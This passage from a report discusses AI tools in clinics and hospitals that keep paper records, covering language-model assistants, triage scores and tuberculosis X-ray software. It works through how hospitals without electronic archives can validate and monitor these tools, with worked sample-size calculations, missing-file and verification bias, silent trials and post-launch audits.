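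Another trial of the same idea gives more reason for caution about judging care from notes. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery*, tested a language model at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria. Health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of patients after seeing its feedback. Academic doctors who read some of the notes preferred the plans made with the model's help, but doctors working at the clinics saw little or no improvement. The feedback also led to fewer malaria tests that would have been negative. It led to more tests for anaemia and urinary infections, but these did not clearly find more cases.

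Those health workers also had an EHR, and the study turned their entries into a standard type of clinical note for the model (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality*). A health worker could type a similar note into a phone, so the model doesn't require an EHR. But neither the Kenyan nor the Nigerian study shows whether staff who already write on paper would keep typing notes into a phone as well.

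### Phone and voice tools without an electronic record

A chat assistant can answer a health worker's question without being connected to any record. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026) examines how ChatGPT-3.5 affected health workers' answers to patients' questions in Nigeria. According to a summary by CHW Central (2025), 36 doctors, nurses and community health workers answered questions with and without ChatGPT. Clinicians and patients rated the assisted answers as more accurate, complete and empathetic.

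This is encouraging for clinics that keep paper notes, especially since ChatGPT-3.5 is now a very old model. But answering a question is easier to study than treating a patient. A health worker who doesn't notice that a child is breathing fast won't ask the assistant about it, and the assistant has no other source for that information.

Recording speech could reduce the typing. In *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) plan to record community health workers' consultations in two districts of Rwanda, transcribe the recordings and have language models analyse them. They aim to find out whether the models could help with referrals and treatment plans. The study will observe consultations, so even good results would not show that patients do better when health workers receive the models' advice.

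A recording could also capture something the health worker forgot to write down, such as a mother's remark that her child had a seizure. It would miss anything nobody said aloud, such as a breathing rate counted silently, but the health worker could read measurements out. Speech recognition can get a number or a medicine's name wrong, so she would need to check the transcript before acting on advice based on it.

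Horizon 1000 could provide better evidence if some of its clinics still use paper and researchers compare patients' outcomes at those clinics with and without the assistant.

### Tools that need a continuous feed

Hospital models that update a patient's risk throughout the stay are the hardest to run where notes are kept on paper, because they need new data day and night. On a ward of 30 patients, hourly readings of five vital signs would produce 3,600 numbers a day. Connected monitors can send these automatically, but nurses could not type them in and still care for the patients.

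Even if nurses took readings only every four hours, they would still produce 900 numbers a day. A model trained on hourly data might also give unreliable predictions when most of the readings were missing. The ward would do better to use a paper score at each round. It would miss some patients who got worse between rounds, but so would any tool that relied on the same readings.

### Writing everything twice

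If a clinic has to keep its paper notes, anything staff type for a tool is extra work, as it was for the health workers in Kilimanjaro who recorded each patient both ways. The amount depends on the tool. A nurse who types 150 characters a minute would need four minutes for a 600-character note like those at Penda, or 2 hours and 40 minutes a day for 40 patients. Typing eight numbers for a triage score might take 20 seconds per patient, or about 13 minutes a day. Reading a 100-word note aloud would take just under a minute, or perhaps 35 minutes a day, plus time to correct the transcript.

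The Manila screening project also recorded its data twice, first on paper forms and later in a computer. This did not delay the X-ray software, because the image was already digital and the software needed nothing from the form. The project needed the typed data for monitoring, but staff could decide whether a person needed a sputum test without it.

A clinic could save time by using a language model only for difficult cases. Penda's first version of AI Consult worked this way. Clinicians had to press a button to get advice, and they did so in about 60% of visits. But a clinician who is confidently wrong won't ask for help, so Penda's second version checked every visit automatically. That is practical only if clinicians already type every note.

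Staff could also type the note once and print it for the paper file, if the rules allow it. Or they could photograph the handwritten page and check the text that software extracts from it.

### When the power or connection fails

During a power cut, a phone app that stores its own equation works until the battery runs out. X-ray screening is more vulnerable because both the machine and the software need electricity. Codlin and colleagues list unreliable power, the cost of new equipment and a lack of local technicians among the reasons hospitals still use older film machines.

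A language model on a company's servers also needs a connection at the moment of the decision. Even at Penda, which has good equipment, AI Consult slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, and its answers often came too late. Engineers rewrote the software and brought the average response time below three seconds. Penda also preferred GPT-4o to models that reasoned for longer, because a better answer would be little use if it came after the patient had left.

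Failures are most dangerous when nobody notices them. During the first month at Penda, an infant with vomiting, fever and low blood oxygen died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. The alerts did not always appear on the screen then, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen them.

An early design of AI Consult showed nothing when it found no problems, so clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. Penda added a green tick to show that the check had finished. A clinic with a weak connection would need a similar signal, because a nurse who sees no warning might otherwise assume the model had checked a prescription it never received.

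## How to validate a tool without an electronic archive

A nurse could use a triage score developed elsewhere on the feverish two-year-old without anyone training a new model, but the hospital would still need to test the score. The South African COVID-19 model ranked Sudanese patients only slightly better than chance, and doctors there would have seen no warning on the screen. Finding such a failure requires comparing predictions with outcomes in patients like the hospital's own.

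A hospital with an electronic archive can validate a tool in a few days. An analyst runs the tool on last year's patients, using only what staff knew when each patient arrived, and checks the predictions against the recorded outcomes. A hospital with paper records can run the same test, but somebody has to assemble every patient's signs and outcome by hand, so the amount of work depends mainly on the number of patients.

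### How many patients a test needs

Suppose the hospital wants to know the score's sensitivity, which here is the share of dying children that it flags. Only the children who die count towards this figure. If sensitivity is near 90% and the hospital wants to know it to within 5 percentage points, it needs

1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 138.3,

or 139 deaths. The 1.96 means that about 95 in 100 such studies would come within 5 points of the truth. If 5% of children die, staff have to follow about 2,780 arrivals to observe 139 deaths. That is more than the 1,781 children the hospital would need to build a model with ten parameters.

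| Patients with the outcome | Arrivals needed to test sensitivity | Patients needed to build a model |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 695 | 898 |
| 5% | 2,780 | 1,781 |
| 2% | 6,950 | 3,320 |
| 1% | 13,900 | 5,613 |

When the outcome is rare, testing a model requires more patients than building one. Testing requires 139 deaths, however long they take to occur, while the formula for building a model gives only about 56 deaths at a death rate of 1%.

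A rougher estimate needs far fewer patients. Estimating sensitivity to within 10 percentage points takes 35 deaths, or 700 arrivals at a 5% death rate. That would be enough to detect a score that misses half the deaths.

Staff can also save work by choosing which files to read. If the ward register shows who died, they can pull the files of all 139 children who died and 300 randomly chosen survivors, instead of all 2,780. At seven minutes a file, that takes 51 hours instead of 324. Sensitivity depends only on the children who died and specificity only on the survivors, so the sampling doesn't bias either. To check calibration, the analyst has to weight each sampled survivor by about nine, because the 300 represent 2,641.

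This shortcut reduces the reading but not the number of patients the hospital must see. Scott (2025), in *Clinical evaluation of computer aided*, tested X-ray software on 501 people with tuberculosis and 938 without it. Finding the cases required studies with 20,770 participants, 530 of whom had the disease.

### Testing on old paper charts

The quickest test uses existing paper files. A records officer draws a sample from the register, finds each file and types in the signs recorded on arrival, and an analyst calculates the score. The person typing should not know whether the child died, because this could influence how they read an unclear note such as "sleepy". The test works only if clinicians recorded the score's inputs. Few old files are likely to show whether the mother was worried, which is an input to the Ugandan triage score.

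Missing files are a bigger problem. *Palliative care needs at a South African district hospital* reports that staff found only 44% of the files the study needed. Patients whose files were missing may have been sicker than the rest, or they may have had short illnesses that doctors cured, so the direction of the error is unclear. *All-cause and cause-specific mortality rates for Kisumu County* left out 20% of deaths at two Kenyan hospitals and describes poor filing and unavailable files. *Verifying causes of death in Thailand* lacked adequate records for 931 hospital deaths, perhaps partly because some patients died too soon after admission for staff to write much.

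The damage depends on which files are missing. Suppose 50 of 1,000 children died, the score flagged 40 of those 50, and the hospital has lost the files of 20 children who died.

- If it lost them at random, about 24 of the remaining 30 were flagged, so sensitivity is still 80%. But the death rate in the files is now 3.1% instead of 5%, so a well-calibrated score seems to predict far too many deaths. A hospital that "corrected" this would make every child's predicted risk too low.
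- If the lost files belong to children who died within hours, the score probably flagged all 20. Only 20 of the remaining 30 were flagged, so its sensitivity seems to be 67%.

Staff should therefore start from a list of deaths, such as the register or the death notifications, rather than from the files on the shelf. If the list has 50 deaths and they find files for 30, the analyst can count each of those 30 as 50/30 deaths. This corrects the death rate, but not the bias from files that went missing because the children died quickly. The hospital should at least report how many files were missing among the dead and among the survivors.

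### Running the tool silently on new patients

In a silent evaluation, the tool runs on new patients but the staff treating them don't see its output. A nurse records each child's signs, the phone stores the predicted risk without displaying it, and somebody adds the outcome later. A hospital doesn't need the finished app, because an analyst can apply the tool's equation to the recorded signs afterwards.

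A silent trial, in which staff don't see the predicted risk, tests the tool on measurements that local staff take from local patients, including those affected by faulty sensors or crying children. It also shows how often an input is missing and how many children the tool would have sent to the front of the queue. It can't show whether staff would believe the tool or whether children would do better. The trial can't be completely silent, because a nurse who finds dangerously low oxygen has to tell the doctor, even if the predicted risk stays hidden.

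*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported measures such as AUROC, but far fewer described checking the tool's output against what was actually wrong with the patients. This check is also the hardest step for a hospital with paper records, because it has to find out each patient's outcome for itself. The review found no formal guidelines for running silent trials. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, also see the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap.

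### Deaths after patients go home

A ward's records list a child who leaves hospital alive as a survivor, even if she dies a week later. In *Validation of a risk-prediction model for pediatric post-discharge mortality after hospital admission*, Hooft, Umuhoza and colleagues (2025) followed 1,218 young children admitted to two Rwandan hospitals with infections. Of these, 57 died in hospital and another 58 died within six months of leaving, half of them in the first 29 days. Discharge records alone would have missed the deaths after discharge, which were half the total.

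The researchers tested five Ugandan models for predicting children's deaths after hospital discharge. They phoned families two, four and six months after discharge, and visited those who had no phone or didn't answer. They completed follow-up for about 97% of the children who had left hospital alive. The models had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.75 in Rwanda. Predicted risks below 10% were close to the observed death rates, but too few children died for the researchers to check higher predicted risks, which matter most to a clinic deciding whom to visit at home.

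Patient files are a poor substitute for this kind of follow-up. *A comparison of death recording by health centres and civil registration* found that files at South African HIV treatment programmes recorded only 35% of known deaths, even though these programmes had more resources than most. It cites another South African study, outside a research setting, where the figure was 16%.

Text messages cost less than calls, but the families who reply may differ from those who don't. *Exploring two-way text messages for post-discharge follow-up and quality improvement* (Huxford, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Gulu hospital in Uganda that texted the families of 6,826 children a week after they went home. Families could reply "1" if the child had improved or "2" if not. The monthly reply rate was 20% in April 2023 and 40% in June 2024, after the team had added reminders, moved the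 message from morning to afternoon and shown families how to answer.

Nurses phoned the families who did not reply to the texts and those who reported no improvement. They learned of three deaths, all among children whose families had not replied, so the hospital would have missed all three if it had relied on replies alone. A hospital with little money could use texts to reduce the number of calls, but it would still have to phone families who don't reply or who report no improvement.

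The length of follow-up should suit the decision. A score used to decide which child a nurse sees first should predict what happens within days, so a follow-up call after one or two weeks is probably enough. A death five months later may have little to do with the child's breathing rate on arrival.

### When only flagged patients get the confirming test

Tuberculosis screening has a different problem with outcomes, because confirming the disease requires a sputum test, and programmes often test only people with symptoms or an abnormal X-ray. This creates verification bias, meaning that a person's chance of getting the sputum test depends on the result of the tool being evaluated, or on something related to it.

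Suppose software screens 10,000 people and flags 600, of whom 80 have tuberculosis. Another 40 people with the disease are among the 9,400 it did not flag. If the programme tests only the flagged people, it finds only the 80 cases that the software caught, so the software seems to have a sensitivity of 100%. Its true sensitivity is 80 in 120, or 67%.

The programme can correct for this by also testing a random sample of the people the tool did not flag. If it tests 10% of them, it should find about 4 cases among 940 people. Multiplying by 10 gives an estimate of 40 missed cases, which the programme can use to correct its estimate of sensitivity. With only about 4 cases found, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 88%. Testing 30% narrows the range to 53–79% but requires 2,820 tests. A programme can often get a more precise estimate by testing a larger share of people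 who scored just below the threshold, where missed cases are more likely, and weighting the results to account for the uneven sampling.

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond overall accuracy*, recommend either testing everyone or sampling the unflagged people in this way. Many evaluations have done neither. *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey* compared commercial products in South Africa. It left out people who had no symptoms and a clear X-ray because they had received no confirming test, although some of them may have had tuberculosis.

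Researchers can instead try to correct for missing tests statistically. Keter, Vanobberghen and colleagues (2024) simulated a survey in *Simultaneous alleviation of verification and reference standard biases* and found that counting untested people as healthy worked well if fewer than 3% of the population had tuberculosis. But they assumed that only 0.1% of the people who did not qualify for a test had the disease, a figure that a programme doesn't know. When they applied several methods to a real South African survey, the estimated share of people with tuberculosis stayed between 0.7% and 0.9%. In a Lesotho survey that Chen and colleagues describe, the estimate ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on how researchers treated the untested people. A few hundred extra sputum tests would be more convincing than any of these adjustments.

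The confirming test can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues also describe a study of people who lived with tuberculosis patients, in which a single routine sputum test found only 7 of 23 cases. Software that flagged the other 16 would have seemed to raise false alarms.

### Other hospitals, expert readers and randomised trials

Hospitals that pool their data can test a model on each hospital in turn after training it on the others. Tuti and colleagues did this with their form-reading software at eight Kenyan hospitals, and its average accuracy on handwritten fields was plausibly between 94.2% and 96.7%.

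The range for a ninth hospital should be wider, because hospitals differ. Based on the variation Tuti and colleagues report, most similar hospitals would score between roughly 91% and 98%. Even this may be optimistic for a small rural hospital, since all eight hospitals had large newborn units, used the same forms and belonged to the same research network. This design also requires each hospital to know its patients' outcomes, so it spreads the work of collecting data across hospitals but doesn't remove it.

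There may be no single outcome to compare with a language-model assistant's advice. Experts can instead read the notes and judge whether the advice was safe, preferably without knowing what happened to the patient. Their review can find dangerous suggestions quickly, but they see only what someone wrote down. *A pediatric death audit in a large referral hospital in Malawi* found that referral notes were often missing and that doctors had made many diagnoses without tests, so the reviewers probably counted too many deaths from sepsis and malaria. Hospital records in rich countries have gaps too. *Problems in care and avoidability of death after discharge from intensive care*, a British study that relied on paper documents, excluded 52 of its 352 cases because the records were incomplete or unavailable.

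Only a randomised trial gives strong evidence that patients do better because of a tool. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues at Penda, experts preferred the notes that clinicians wrote with AI, but patients had no clear benefit. A trial needs about 13,500 children to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 5% to 4%, or more if it randomises clinicians instead of children. A hospital with 100 admissions a week would need more than two and a half years to enrol that many.

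A cheaper design compares the trend in outcomes before and after a hospital introduces a tool. *Implementation of Smart Triage combined with a quality improvement program for children* uses this design in Kenya and Uganda. Since the hospitals introduced the triage tool and the improvement programme together, the comparison can't separate their effects. Most district hospitals would do better to test a tool's accuracy locally and rely on trials elsewhere for evidence of benefit.

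### Testing Smart Triage in East Africa

Researchers can test a tool without an archive by collecting new data, as Kigo and colleagues (2024) did with Smart Triage. They tested the nine-predictor Ugandan score on 5,003 children at two Kenyan hospitals, Mbagathi and Kiambu. Timekeepers noted when each child arrived, and study nurses approached the first eligible child in each half-hour. The nurses entered the child's signs into a tablet, and a hospital clinician outside the study decided whether to admit the child.

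The outcome combined admission for more than 24 hours, early death in hospital and referral to another hospital within 48 hours. Researchers phoned families after seven days to find out what had happened to children who went home. They worked only on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., and did not enrol children who needed treatment within 15 minutes of arriving. The study therefore provides little evidence about nights or the most obvious emergencies, though nurses can generally recognise those emergencies without a score.

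Across both hospitals, the AUROC was 0.821, but the predicted risks were too high. At Mbagathi, only 136 (29%) of the 463 children with a predicted risk of at least 40% had the outcome. The calibration slope was 1.00 at Kiambu, which is ideal, but 0.72 at Mbagathi. A slope below 1 means that the gap between high and low predicted risks is too wide, so a single correction to the overall risk suited Kiambu better than Mbagathi.

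Kigo and colleagues attribute the high predictions partly to malaria. The score rates pale children as higher risk because malaria often causes anaemia and the Ugandan hospital is in a malarial area. The two Kenyan hospitals are in areas without local malaria transmission, so fewer children there were pale.

The study also shows why the number of outcomes matters. The researchers planned for at least 1,117 children and 64 outcomes, a target they calculated with software designed for building models rather than testing them. With 64 outcomes, a sensitivity of 90% would be uncertain by about 7 percentage points either way. The study ended up with 338 outcomes, but only 112 were in Kiambu, where sensitivity at the lower cut-off was 81%, with a plausible range of 74% to 88%.

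A larger study, published ten days after this one, added three Ugandan hospitals. *Geographical validation of the Smart Triage Model by age group* reports an AUROC of 0.81 for 11,595 children under five. It also used data from the same two Kenyan hospitals, so it is not a fully independent confirmation. But it was large enough to show that the score performed much worse among the 404 babies under a month old, with an AUROC of only 0.62. At the lower cut-off, the score missed about a third of the babies in this group who needed admission or had another bad outcome.

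The researchers then estimated new weights for newborns, which raised the AUROC to 0.83. They measured this on the same babies they used to estimate the weights, though they held back a tenth at a time for testing. The new equation greatly lowers a baby's predicted risk if the baby has swelling from excess fluid, which makes little medical sense and probably reflects how few babies had it. The newborn version needs testing on other babies before a hospital uses it.

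Phone calls were useful here too, because clinicians had not admitted 23 of the 50 children who died. A test based on ward files would have missed those 23 deaths, which are the ones a triage score might help prevent.

### What guidelines and regulators ask for

TRIPOD+AI is a 2024 checklist of what researchers should report when they build or test a prediction model. It includes where their patients came from, how they defined and measured the outcome, how they chose the number of patients and how they handled missing data. It also includes how well the model ranks patients by risk, how closely its predicted risks match the observed rates (calibration), and any differences in performance between groups of patients. Because the checklist covers only reporting, a poor study can still meet it by describing its flaws.

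PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps readers judge those faults. Its questions cover the patients, the predictors, the outcome and the analysis. For example, readers check whether the researchers determined the outcome the same way for everyone. A tuberculosis study would fail on that point if it tested only the people the tool flagged. Nkhono and colleagues used PROBAST+AI to assess the 26 models for hospitalised children in their review. Neither guideline requires an electronic archive, and a well-run study with paper forms and phone calls can satisfy both.

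For tuberculosis software, the WHO advises programmes to set the threshold separately for each setting and population. *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted* (2021) gives a study protocol for this. Once the threshold is set, the WHO wants programmes to keep comparing the software with human readers and sputum tests, and to track the share of X-rays it flags.

Approval by a national regulator doesn't replace a local test. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most AI devices as substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, a route that doesn't require a trial showing that patients benefit. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that researchers found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only 3 of 1,357 authorised AI devices, and registered prospective trials for 2.5%.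 A ministry of health can reasonably ask a supplier for a test in a comparable hospital, even if the product has FDA clearance.

### Checking the tool after launch

A tool that passes its first test can get worse when the patients, the treatments or the software change. Chen and colleagues describe an update to one tuberculosis product that raised the median score from 0.35 to 0.61. At the old threshold, specificity fell from 45.8% to 23.1%, so many more healthy people would have needed sputum tests. They recommend keeping the same version in use and running any new version silently alongside it before switching.

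The easiest warning sign to monitor is a change in the share of patients the tool flags, which staff can count each week without knowing any outcomes. If the share jumps from 20% to 35%, the cause may be an outbreak, a broken thermometer or a software update. The tool could still be flagging the wrong patients when the share is stable, so the hospital also needs to audit charts regularly.

Suppose a ward admits 400 children a month and 20 die. Each month, a records officer could pull the files of all 20, plus 40 random survivors, and note whether the score had flagged each child. At seven minutes a file, this takes about seven hours. If the true sensitivity is 90%, the score should flag about 18 of the 20 deaths. It would flag 15 or fewer about once every two years by chance, so one bad month is a reason to review the files but not to abandon the tool. Three months of audits give 60 deaths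 and a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, and a full year reduces the margin to about 4.

The audit can reuse the original test's methods. It should start from the register, to show which files are missing, and include calls to a sample of families whose children went home. Hospitals have few examples to copy. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence on how organisations monitor, adapt and retire these tools in practice.

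A score can also seem inaccurate because it helps staff prevent deaths. For example, 20 of every 100 flagged children might have died before launch. If nurses now give flagged children oxygen sooner and only 12 die, the score will seem to overestimate the risk of death. If the hospital recalibrated the score to match the lower death rate, it would lower the predicted risk of children who survive only because they were flagged, and some might then fall below the cut-off for closer monitoring. The audit form therefore needs a space for staff to record what they did after the flag.
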